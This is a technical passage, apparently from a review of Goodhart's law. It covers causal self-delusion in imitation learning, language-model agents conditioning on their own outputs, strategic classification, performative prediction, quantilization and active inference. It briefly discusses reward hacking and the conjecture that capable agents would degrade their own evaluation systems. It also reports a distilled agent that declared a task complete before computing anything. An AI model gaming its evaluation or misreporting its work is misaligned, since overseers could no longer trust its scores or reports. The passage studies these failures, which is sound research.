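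The remedy for measurement error also does not apply, because the recorded returns are exact and are the true goal. Even a planner that knows the odds perfectly makes the mistake. It needs the probability of winning under do(gamble), which is 10%, but it uses the probability of winning given both the gamble and success, which is almost 1. The error comes from conditioning on the result as well as the action, since nothing hidden influences the action here and conditioning on it alone would do no harm.

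The causal description fits return-conditioned policies better than it fits Levine's planner. In the three-action task, an agent that compared the probability of a return of 1 under do(a) for each action would choose correctly, because that probability is 1 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble. The same comparison does not correct Levine's planner, because gambling makes the optimality variable more probable (10% against 0.01%). The exponential likelihood builds in a preference for risk, which the causal comparison does not remove. Part of the defect is therefore in the likelihood, which the mapping's causal line does not mention.

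## Conditioning on one's own actions when a cause is hidden

The planner that preferred the gamble conditioned on a success nobody had observed. An agent can make a related mistake by conditioning on its own action, even though that action did happen. If the people in its training data acted on facts hidden from the agent, the agent may treat its own choice as evidence about those facts.

### The prize-or-frog problem

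*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this mistake with a game involving two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Write Θ for the box with the prize, A for the box someone opens and O for what they find. The causal graph has three arrows:

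- Θ → A, because the expert chooses the box according to where the prize is.
- Θ → O, because the location of the prize affects what the opened box contains.
- A → O, because the player finds the contents of the box they open.

Θ is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome, and the imitator cannot see it.

The records favour neither box, so the imitator picks one at random, say box 1. Suppose it then conditions on A = 1. The expert opens box 1 whenever the prize is there and never otherwise, so Bayes' rule gives

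P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

P(prize | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The imitator is now certain of the prize, and it would have been just as certain after opening box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The same calculation is correct for a spectator, who should expect a prize after seeing the expert open box 1.

The *do-operator* separates the two cases. To compute with do(A = 1), one deletes every arrow into A, because the location of the prize had no influence on the imitator's choice. The expert's habits then drop out of Bayes' rule, and the belief about Θ stays at ½:

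P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

This matches how often the imitator actually wins.

### Why the joint distribution does not settle the question

In half of the expert's games, the prize is in box 1 and the expert opens box 1. In the other half, the prize is in box 2 and the expert opens box 2. In a different game, the player chooses freely and a host puts the prize in whichever box the player reaches for. The joint distribution of Θ, A and O can be the same, but the first arrow now runs from A to Θ. Because no arrows point into A, there are none to delete when we intervene on it. P(prize | do(A = 1)) is therefore 1, and a player who chooses box 1 is right to be certain of finding the prize.

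Even complete records of the expert's play, including the location of the prize, would not be enough to tell these two games apart. That requires knowing the direction of the arrow or running an experiment, such as letting the imitator open boxes and counting the frogs.

The result of ½ depends on the chance of a prize when the player opens the wrong box. The records also lack this number, because the expert never opens the wrong box, but we know from the rules of the game that it is zero.

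### Past actions and past observations

For longer tasks, Ortega and colleagues treat the agent's past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence. If the hidden state θ stays the same throughout and each round depends only on θ and the current action, the two possible posteriors are

- conditioning on actions: P(θ) × the product over rounds of P(action | θ) × P(observation | θ, action)
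- intervening: P(θ) × the product over rounds of P(observation | θ, action)

Their example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator conditions on its own pull, the odds that the pulled arm is the best, rather than any one other arm, are multiplied by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so every losing pull doubles them. If the imitator instead treats its pulls as interventions, the choice of arm is not evidence, so a win triples the odds and a loss divides them by three.

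The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With conditioning, the agent settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of these it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only 5 times. With interventions, it pulled the best arm 14 times out of 15 in the last five rounds of each run combined.

The imitator chooses its next action from

P(next action) = the sum over θ of P(action | θ) × P(θ | do(past actions), past observations)

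The agent can easily sample from this sum by drawing one θ from the posterior and acting as the expert would if that θ were true. This is *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for balancing exploration against using what is already known. Here it follows from the causal rule, though practitioners often treat it as a rule of thumb. The posterior is broad at first, so the agent tries many arms. As results come in, the posterior narrows, and under general conditions the agent's behaviour converges to the expert's.

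### Choosing a goal and conditioning on it

Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent deludes itself in the same way when it picks a goal and conditions on reaching it. Suppose a traveller can cross a frozen lake or take the road. The ice is thick on 20% of days. An expert who can judge the ice crosses on those days and always arrives on time. On other days the expert takes the road, which gets a traveller there on time 25% of the time, whatever the ice is like. An imitator that conditions on arriving on time computes

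P(thick ice | on time) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%

and therefore crosses the lake half the time. But wanting to be on time does not thicken the ice. The imitator's real chance of arriving on time is 20% across the lake and 25% by road. Return-conditioned policies made a similar error about luck, but here the hidden state exists before the agent acts, and the expert knew it.

### When conditioning is safe

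Conditioning and intervening give the same prediction when no hidden variable influences both the action and the outcome. If the expert in the box game had also been guessing, the choice of box would carry no information about the prize, and the imitator could condition on it safely. The predictions also match if the imitator can see Θ, because its own action then provides no further information about Θ.

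The error is small when observations nearly reveal Θ. Suppose each box game has a label that names the right box 99% of the time. An imitator that picks each box as often as the expert does given the label wins 98% of the time. If it conditions on its own choice, it expects to win every time, so it overestimates its win rate by only two percentage points. With a label that is right 90% of the time, it overestimates by 18 points.

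*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses the agent's history in this way to infer what the expert could see. But extra inputs can mislead. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), the wind affects both a compass and the expert's turns, so the compass reading predicts the turns in the training data even though it has no effect on what happens next.

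### Training with factual and counterfactual signals

An agent trained only to predict the expert's records will learn to condition on actions. Ortega and colleagues propose a different training procedure, in which the expert is present and knows the hidden state:

1. The agent gives a probability for each action the expert might take.
2. It samples its own action from these probabilities and adds that action to the history.
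3. The expert reveals what they would have done at this point.
4. The agent incurs a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action, which then plays no further part.
5. The environment responds to the agent's action, and the agent learns to predict the response in the usual way.

The expert's answer is the *counterfactual* signal and the environment's response is the *factual* one. The agent chose its actions without knowing the hidden state, so the actions in these histories carry no extra information about that state. An agent that treated them as evidence would predict the expert's answers less accurately and receive a larger penalty. The paper proves that the best possible agent under this training treats its past actions as interventions.

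The method does not work with recorded demonstrations alone. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded expert, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a different hidden state, so adding more recordings does not help. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that an agent can correct its predictions without the expert if it can act and retrain on the results. Their example is a trader who knows whether a share is about to rise or fall and always profits. A model trained on the trader's orders, but without that knowledge, predicts that any order will make a profit, when only half of its own orders do. After retraining on its own orders, including the losses, it predicts its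 chance of profit correctly, though it still does not know which way the share will move.

Ignoring one's own actions can also hurt performance. In a puzzle from *PAST* (2026), a string of binary digits passes a check only if all its digits are equal. A teacher with access to a hidden digit repeats it and always passes. The paper proves that a student which learns to match this teacher digit by digit, on strings the student wrote itself, keeps guessing each digit at random. A ten-digit string then passes with probability 1/512. A student that conditioned on its own first digit would repeat it and pass every time. Conditioning is safe here because the hidden digit affects only the teacher's actions, and the check depends only on the string.

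### Tests in language-model agents

A language model's input includes its own earlier output along with the rest of the conversation. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that cannot identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and base later output on it.

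A clean test would hide from the model a fact that the writers of the training data knew, and would vary whether the model or someone else wrote the text while keeping the text the same. Each of the tests from 2025 and 2026 does only part of this.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns, and replaced their earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even for models with over 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect when the history was correct. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. The prompt contained all the numbers, so the task had no hidden fact, but the errors could still be evidence about how reliable the writer is. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models drift towards a personality that makes mistakes.

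In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations, and a second model judged that GPT-5.2 relied too heavily on earlier assistant replies in 104 of 729 turns. Every flagged problem in the three most common categories disappeared when filler text replaced those replies. This shows that the content of the replies mattered, not just their length, but the filler also removed any mistakes they contained. The replies came from old ChatGPT logs, so GPT-5.2 had not written them, although it once apologised for the filler as if it had written it.

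*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports the closest match to the slot-machine runs. Gemma2 2B, a small model, became more certain of choosing an arm the more often that arm appeared in its context, even when the arm gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter version avoided this but stuck to the best of the few arms it had tried. Similar greediness could explain why the agents in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) committed to one of two helpers within a few rounds, often the worse one.

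In other tests, a model learns to copy a teacher that has seen the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 correct mathematical solutions. The model's score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2% when the teacher had the answer in view while writing the solutions, but only to 51.0% when it did not. The informed solutions contained far fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "maybe", and the model copied that confidence without the knowledge behind it. They were also shorter, about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000, so part of the drop may come from the model learning to reason less.

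In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write code to operate nine simulated apps. The teacher was the same model with a short instruction for the task added to its prompt. The table gives the average of eight success rates, in per cent.

| | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Copying the informed teacher | Practising with the instruction |
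|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.4 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3 | 25.6 | 5.3 | 27.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.0 | 27.2 | 0.6 | 32.5 |

In one task, the agent that had copied the teacher called the wrong function, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable that did not exist. The last column shows the team's own method, which adds the instruction to the prompt for tasks the agent mostly fails and then trains the agent on the reward alone.

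This training resembles counterfactual teaching, despite looking like self-delusion, because the teacher responds to the student's own actions. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the best such student matches the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the teacher might know. That average can still be a bad policy. If players of the box game could lift a lid and look first, the expert would never do so, and even a perfectly trained imitator wouldn't either. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, calls the problem an *imitation gap* and notes that robotics researchers had found it earlier. Reinforcement learning can reward looking, which may explain part of its advantage in the table.

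### How far a correct causal graph helps

Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers usually treat actions as inputs to a model, not as random variables within it, so they avoid self-delusion automatically. Causal Goodhart is worse in an agent that conditions on its own actions than in a maximiser that uses such a model. Treating the actions as interventions removes the failure if the causal graph is right. But a maximiser that ranks actions by their average results in the expert's records would make the same mistake, so the benefit comes from the graph.

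A correct causal graph also does not fix a wrong reward. If an agent is rewarded for pupils' marks, like the teacher who alters them, then do(higher marks) still earns the reward. In terms of inference, this failure is an error in the likelihood. The graph helps only if the agent's reward depends on what the pupils learn.

If the graph omits a confounder, more observations will not correct the error. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) proves this for agents that coordinate several tools or services. Suppose a hidden factor averages 2 units lower when the agent acts than when the people in the records took the same action, and each unit changes the outcome by 0.5. The best predictor trained on those records will be off by 1 on average, however many records it has. If the outcome feeds into other components, the error can grow, shrink or cancel out.

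Song and Cai's method finds links between components by acting on one and watching the others. If there are 20 true links, and each trial has a 50% chance of including the relevant action and a 40% chance of detecting the response, their formula requires log(20/0.05) / (0.5 × 0.4), or about 30 trials per link, to find all the links with 95% probability. This guarantee doesn't cover false links, and the method can't find a link if the agent never takes the relevant action.

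## Applicants who change their behaviour to suit a scoring rule

Applicants for a university place respond to the rule that selects them because they want the place, whereas nobody in the box game moves the prize in response to how the imitator reasons. Their response is adversarial Goodhart, and it usually damages the likelihood, which describes how often good and bad applicants show a given signal.

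Suppose half the applicants to a university are good, and 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones hold a certificate. By Bayes' rule, a holder is good with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. The university then announces that it will use the certificate, and half of the bad applicants who lack one obtain it. Now 60% of bad applicants hold it, so the probability that a holder is good falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 57%. If every applicant obtains one, the probability is 50%, the same as the prior. If the university keeps using the old likelihoods, it computes 80% in all three cases.

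### Lost calibration and lost information

This failure costs the university in two ways. Suppose its model gives everyone in a group a probability p of being good, when the true share is s. The average squared error is then

s × (1 − s) + (p − s)²

The term s × (1 − s) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true share, and (p − s)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The table averages both over all applicants, including those without a certificate, who have a 20% chance of being good under the old model.

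| | Nobody responds | Half of the bad applicants without one obtain it | Everyone obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of holders who are good | 80% | 57% | 50% |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.238 | 0.250 |
| Penalty for wrong probabilities | 0 | 0.042 | 0.090 |
| Total loss of the old model | 0.160 | 0.280 | 0.340 |

Someone who ignored certificates and gave every applicant a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.250. In the middle column, the old model's loss is already higher than that.

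A model that includes the applicants' response is calibrated again, which removes the penalty but not the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a good student is worth 1 to the university and a bad one −2. Each certificate holder was originally worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. In the middle column, a holder is worth −0.29, but a university with the old model still expects 0.4 from each and admits them, as would a maximiser that selects on the certificate. With the updated model, the university admits nobody and gets 0. The update corrects its false confidence but doesn't recover the 0.4 per holder that the certificate used to provide.

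### Choosing a rule that anticipates the response

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the problem as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant can then change their features, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes any change that secures acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury looks for the rule that best classifies people by their original features once everyone has responded. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium.

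One example is a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. Parents can respond by filling an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with more than 50 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02. A family will buy up to almost 100 books to get in, so the school should set the bar at 150. Families that started with more than 50 will reach it, and the rest will not try. The number of books remains informative because every family can add the same number, which preserves their order. However, a family with 60 books has to buy 90 more that nobody reads.

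Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold like this is enough whenever the cost is *separable*, which roughly means that each set of features has a number attached and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their numbers. Their algorithm then gets as close to the best possible accuracy as Jury likes, given enough labelled examples. For general costs, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, even if Jury knows everyone's correct label. Hardt and colleagues also tested the algorithm on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where a spammer loses revenue by removing a link to malware. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right.

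An institution that wants to keep its rule secret may fail, Hardt and colleagues argue, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. An institution could also reveal its rule partially, by announcing a set of candidate rules that includes the real one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies this option when applicants have a prior over possible rules. Choosing the best set to announce is NP-hard if their prior can take any form.

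### Retraining on the applicants a model attracts

Many institutions just retrain their models on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this works. The paper uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. As the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the paper makes assumptions about how smoothly people respond to the model, not about what they want.

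A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that result from deploying it. In Jury's game, this is the Stackelberg equilibrium. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data that result from deploying it, no other model has a lower loss. Retraining on those data therefore returns the same model.

Suppose nobody changes their behaviour when the university's model gives certificate holders a 50% chance of being good, but half of the bad applicants without a certificate obtain one when the model gives holders an 80% chance. Suppose also that the true share of holders who are good falls linearly between these points. If the university retrains the model each year on the latest applicants, its estimate for holders goes from 80% to 57%, 75%, 61% and 71%, and eventually settles at 67%. If everyone obtains a certificate at 80%, the estimate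 alternates between 80% and 50% forever.

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues explains the difference. It assumes that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, that the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β, and that the data distribution shifts by at most ε for each unit of change in the parameters. Retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. For squared error, β equals γ, so the factor is the number of points the true share falls for each point the prediction rises. It is 0.76 when the university's figure settles and 1 when it alternates. If any of these conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge.

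They also used credit records for 18,357 people to simulate loan applicants who could change three of their ten recorded features. Repeatedly retraining the scoring rule produced a stable rule within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly to it, but never when they responded strongly.

A stable model can be a poor one. If people respond weakly and the loss is well behaved, every stable model is close to the optimal one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss once people have responded to it.

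*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that even excellent calibration does not prevent this. In its example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and very slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated. Yet the forecaster's loss is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, and nearly all of it comes from the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. A constant forecast of 0% would lower the event's probability to 1% and the loss to 0.01.

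Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even when the loss is quadratic and the response is linear.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this obstacle by letting the institution pick at random from several models. They prove that if a learning algorithm does almost as well over time as the best single model would have done on the same data, an equal mixture of all the models it produced is almost stable, however people respond.

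Farina and Perdomo's result covers responses with sudden jumps, which earlier theorems excluded. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and they cite data from Wisconsin in which the actual chance jumps at the cut-off. Their theory also explains why older data can help. If the university whose figure alternates retrains on all past years, the figure goes from 80% to 50%, then settles at 65%, assuming a straight-line response and equal numbers of holders each year. A stable mixture can still be as uninformative as Perdomo's forecaster.

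### Which assumption each response breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into subtypes, which break different parts of the model. Buying a certificate is an example of what they call a *normal cobra effect*, in which the regulator's incentive leads other agents to raise the metric through a cause that the regulator left out of its model or that had never varied before. Here the regulator is the university. Its causal graph has no arrow from "wants to be admitted" to "has a certificate", so its likelihood is wrong.

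In a *non-causal cobra effect*, agents respond to the incentive by selecting more strongly among the results available to them. Suppose 80% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones pass the exam for the certificate, and those who fail now retake it up to twice. If the attempts are independent, 99.2% of good applicants and 48.8% of bad ones end up with a certificate, and a holder has a 67% chance of being good.

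Here, the model wrongly assumes that a certificate reflects a single attempt. A model that allows for three attempts has a loss of 0.167, barely more than the original 0.160, because three failures are strong evidence that an applicant is bad. Correcting the likelihood therefore recovers nearly all the information, which it could not do when applicants bought their certificates.

Manheim and Garrabrant name another subtype after *Campbell's law*, the observation that using an indicator for decisions tends to corrupt it. In this subtype, the agents select before the regulator does. For example, an employer hires from an agency's shortlist by test score, which reflects ability plus test technique. The agency fills the list with candidates who have good technique and earn it a high commission, and candidates who have poor technique and earn it a low one. The employer picks the top scorers, who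 mostly come from the high-commission group. The employer's prior is wrong because it assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to anything else about the candidates on the list.

### Whether the remedy is to randomise

Demski argues in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* that overcoming adversarial Goodhart seems to require randomisation. The problem belongs to game theory, where randomised strategies are often useful.

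The certificate example supports him. Suppose admission is worth 1 to an applicant, and a certificate costs 0.3 for anyone who doesn't already have one. If the university admits every holder, everyone gets a certificate, and from 100 applicants the university gains 50 and loses 100, for a net loss of 50. If it admits nobody, it gets 0. But if it commits to admitting 30% of holders by lottery, applicants make no profit by buying a certificate, so only the original 50 holders have one. The university admits 15 of them, on average 12 good and 3 bad, for a net gain of 6.

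The lottery does better than either fixed rule, although the university would have gained 20 if no applicants had changed their behaviour. To use the lottery, the university also has to know the price of a certificate, and it turns away 28 of the 40 good holders. Manheim points out in a reply to Demski's post that combining several metrics can also help. He considers a defence good enough once cheating costs people more than pursuing the true goal.

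Demski's own example of a randomised strategy is *quantilization*, the soft optimisation method described earlier, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in a 2016 paper. A *q-quantilizer* samples from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution D. Since the top fraction has a total probability of q under D, rescaling it to 1 multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

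Let c(a) be the cost of an action that the proxy leaves out, and suppose this hidden cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q

Suppose experienced officers award a scholarship, and one in 1,000 of their choices is a forged application that earns the top score and later costs the university 500. The average hidden cost of their choices is 0.5. A maximiser would choose a forgery every time, at a cost of 500. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose a forgery 1% of the time, at an average cost of 5, which is exactly the limit.

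*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilization gives the best available guarantee when the designer knows only a limit on the base distribution's average hidden cost. Demski thinks any solution to Goodhart's law should address the problems quantilization solves, though he does not present it as the final answer.

However, the bound compares the quantilizer with whatever the base distribution has become. If the scholarship attracts more forgers and forgeries rise to 5% of the officers' choices, the officers' average hidden cost rises to 25 and the quantilizer's to 250. The inequality still holds, but the university is far worse off. Randomising can discourage forgers by lowering their chance of success, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

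Hidden benefits create another limit. Suppose 5% of the base choices have a hidden cost of 1,000 and another 5% have a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the average hidden cost is zero. If the top tenth by proxy score includes all the costly choices but none of the beneficial ones, a 0.1-quantilizer has an average hidden cost of 500. Carey proves that if hidden costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

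MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, mentions that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately, the possible increases in the probability of harm multiply. With q = 0.1, three decisions can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning further forward, and a maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. None of the tasks involved an opponent who could respond.

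### Optimising against a model that does not respond

A search against a fixed model finds errors that already existed, though it can look adversarial, as it does when it finds the high-reward outliers of a language model's reward model. Searching for bright proteins changes which sequences the designer picks, but not the true or predicted brightness of any sequence. The use of the certificate, by contrast, changes what kind of person holds one. Failures against a fixed model are therefore regressional or extremal. Quantilization suits them better than it suits adversarial failures, because the base distribution does not change.

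Wang and Huang (2026) disagree in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They treat any optimised AI agent as a party to a contract, like an employee whose employer can measure only part of the job. They prove that if the evaluation influences the agent's behaviour but does not cover every quality that matters, the agent generally puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation misses.

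Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one of them. An agent that gives equal weight to the evaluation and the designer's real goal spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, although an even split would be best for that goal.

The theorem requires only that the agent behaves as if it pursued such a mixture of goals. A search against a fixed score can also meet that condition, so the result does not show that the agent reacts to the use of the score as applicants do. The difference matters in practice because a developer who labels the responses that fool a reward model can correct those errors permanently, whereas the university's new data may be out of date as soon as it acts on them. Wang and Huang reply that each correction tends to bring new gaming in some quality that nobody was monitoring,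 but a search that moves on to the next existing error would produce the same pattern.

They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would go beyond exploiting gaps in an evaluation and degrade the evaluation system itself. Such an agent would be adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and the designer could no longer treat the score as fixed.

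## An agent whose goals are written as a preferred distribution

Every designer so far has begun with a score, such as a reward, a rating or an exam result. In active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, the designer instead gives the agent a *preference distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The agent then chooses actions whose predicted outcomes match those probabilities. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) treat reward as just another observation, which an agent may prefer more or less.

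### Risk, ambiguity and novelty

An active-inference agent ranks its plans by their *expected free energy*, and the lowest value is best. Nuijten and colleagues write it as

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

*Risk* is the KL divergence from the predicted states to the preferred ones. If Q(s) is the probability that a plan leads to state s, and C(s) is that state's probability under the preference distribution, then

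risk = KL(Q‖C) = the sum over s of Q(s) × log(Q(s)/C(s))

*Ambiguity* is how uncertain the agent would still be about its observations if it knew the state. Suppose a delivery robot reads shelf labels. In a lit aisle it reads every label correctly, so the ambiguity is zero. In a dark aisle its camera returns one of three labels with equal probability, so the ambiguity is log(3), or 1.099 nats.

*Novelty* is how much the agent expects to learn about the way the world works. If an untried lever opens one of two shutters, and the robot considers both equally likely, pulling the lever has a novelty of log(2), or about 0.693 nats.

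The table compares four plans when the designer has set the preferred probability at 0.9 for a delivered parcel and 0.1 for a lost one. The lever does not affect the delivery.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Novelty | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit aisle, always delivers | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Dark aisle, always delivers | 0.105 | 1.099 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Lit aisle, always delivers, pulls the lever | 0.105 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.588 |
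| Lit aisle, loses one parcel in ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A preference for losing one parcel in ten

Suppose a delivery robot's preferred distribution assigns probability 0.9 to a parcel being delivered and 0.1 to it being lost. A plan that always delivers has a risk of log(1/0.9) = 0.105, whereas a plan that loses one parcel in ten matches the preferences exactly and has a risk of zero. A robot choosing the lower-risk plan would therefore lose a tenth of the parcels. The designer probably meant that delivery is much better than loss, but the formula treats the two probabilities as target frequencies.

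Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, split risk into two parts:

risk = average of −log C(s) − entropy of the predicted states

This is 0.105 − 0 for the plan that always delivers and 0.325 − 0.325 for the plan that loses a tenth of the parcels. Losing parcels makes the first term worse by 0.220, but the unpredictable result also subtracts 0.325 for entropy. A maximiser that used log C(s) as its reward would ignore the entropy and always deliver, so with the same numbers from the designer, inference leads to a worse outcome than maximising that reward.

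*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) compares matching a preference distribution with maximising it. The distribution had two peaks, at 1 and 4. Maximising put nearly all the predicted outcomes in a sharp spike at the higher peak, while matching reproduced both peaks almost perfectly.

Millidge and colleagues suggest that matching could explain what psychologists call probability matching. When one option is rewarded 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time. If exactly one option is rewarded on each trial, this lowers their success rate from 90% to 82%. Millidge and colleagues accept that matching reduces reward in simple tasks, but argue that the extra exploration may make up for it when the environment changes or has a hidden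 structure to learn.

The same entropy term produces both the exploration and the lost parcels. The entropy of future observations equals the information they give about hidden states plus noise. The ambiguity term cancels the noise, but the robot can see clearly whether a parcel arrived, so finding out that it has lost one still counts as information.

### What sharper preferences cost

A designer can reduce the problem by concentrating preferences on the best outcome. Da Costa and colleagues build the preference distribution from a reward, with C(s) proportional to exp(r(s)/T). They prove that as the temperature T approaches zero, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent picks one that keeps its future states as varied as possible, after allowing for ambiguity.

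At any temperature above zero, a plan that matches the preferences still has the lowest risk. With a preference of 0.99 for delivery, a plan that loses one parcel in a hundred has zero risk and beats one that loses none. The designer can't fix this by setting the preferences to 1 for delivery and 0 for loss, because every plan with any chance of loss would then have infinite risk, and the robot could not rank a 1% loss rate above a 50% one.

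| Preference for delivery | Risk if the robot always delivers | Risk if it loses one in ten | Highest loss rate it accepts to pull the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 | 62% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.144 | 28% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.596 | 11% |

The last column compares certain delivery with a plan that includes pulling the useless lever. With the original preferences, the robot would risk losing up to 62% of its parcels to find out which shutter the lever opens. Sharper preferences make it less willing to do so, but they reduce useful curiosity by the same mechanism. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that the agent behaves as though each step earned

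reward + T × information gain

so lowering the temperature reduces the weight on all information, whether or not it helps with the task.

Sharp preferences also don't guarantee good long-term plans. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard method is sure to find the best action only when it plans one step ahead. The method scores an action by adding up weights for every sequence of actions that starts with it, including sequences the agent would abandon after seeing what happened. A recursive version, *sophisticated inference*, counts only the later actions the agent would choose, and can find the best action over any finite number of steps.

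### Four ways to write the same goal

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that, despite these trade-offs, researchers have hardly studied how designers should write the preference distribution. They tested four versions of the distribution on a 3 × 3 grid, where the agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. It could see its position, but had to learn what each move did and was not told which moves it had made.

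The preferences were either sharp, with nearly all the probability on one square, or soft, with more probability on squares nearer the goal. They either stayed the same throughout or changed at each step, giving the agent a series of intermediate goals. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. Each episode allowed four moves, so there were 256 possible plans, six of which reached the goal.

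Among agents with intermediate goals, all ten with sharp preferences succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences learned more slowly, and some still failed in several episodes after the main learning phase.

Without intermediate goals, both kinds of agent improved at first, but their success rate fell sharply at around episode 50. It then recovered quickly, and at least 60% of the agents reached the goal in most of the remaining episodes. The fall was smaller for agents with sharp preferences, but those with soft preferences did slightly better overall, spending 15.0% of their time on the goal square compared with 14.2%. An agent could reach the goal only at the last of the five time steps, so the maximum was 20%, and these figures mean that the agents reached the goal in about 75% and 71% of episodes.

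### Why an untried plan can look better

Torresan and colleagues trace the failures to the risk term. When an agent has rarely tried a plan, it spreads its predictions over many squares. Such a prediction can have a lower KL divergence from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

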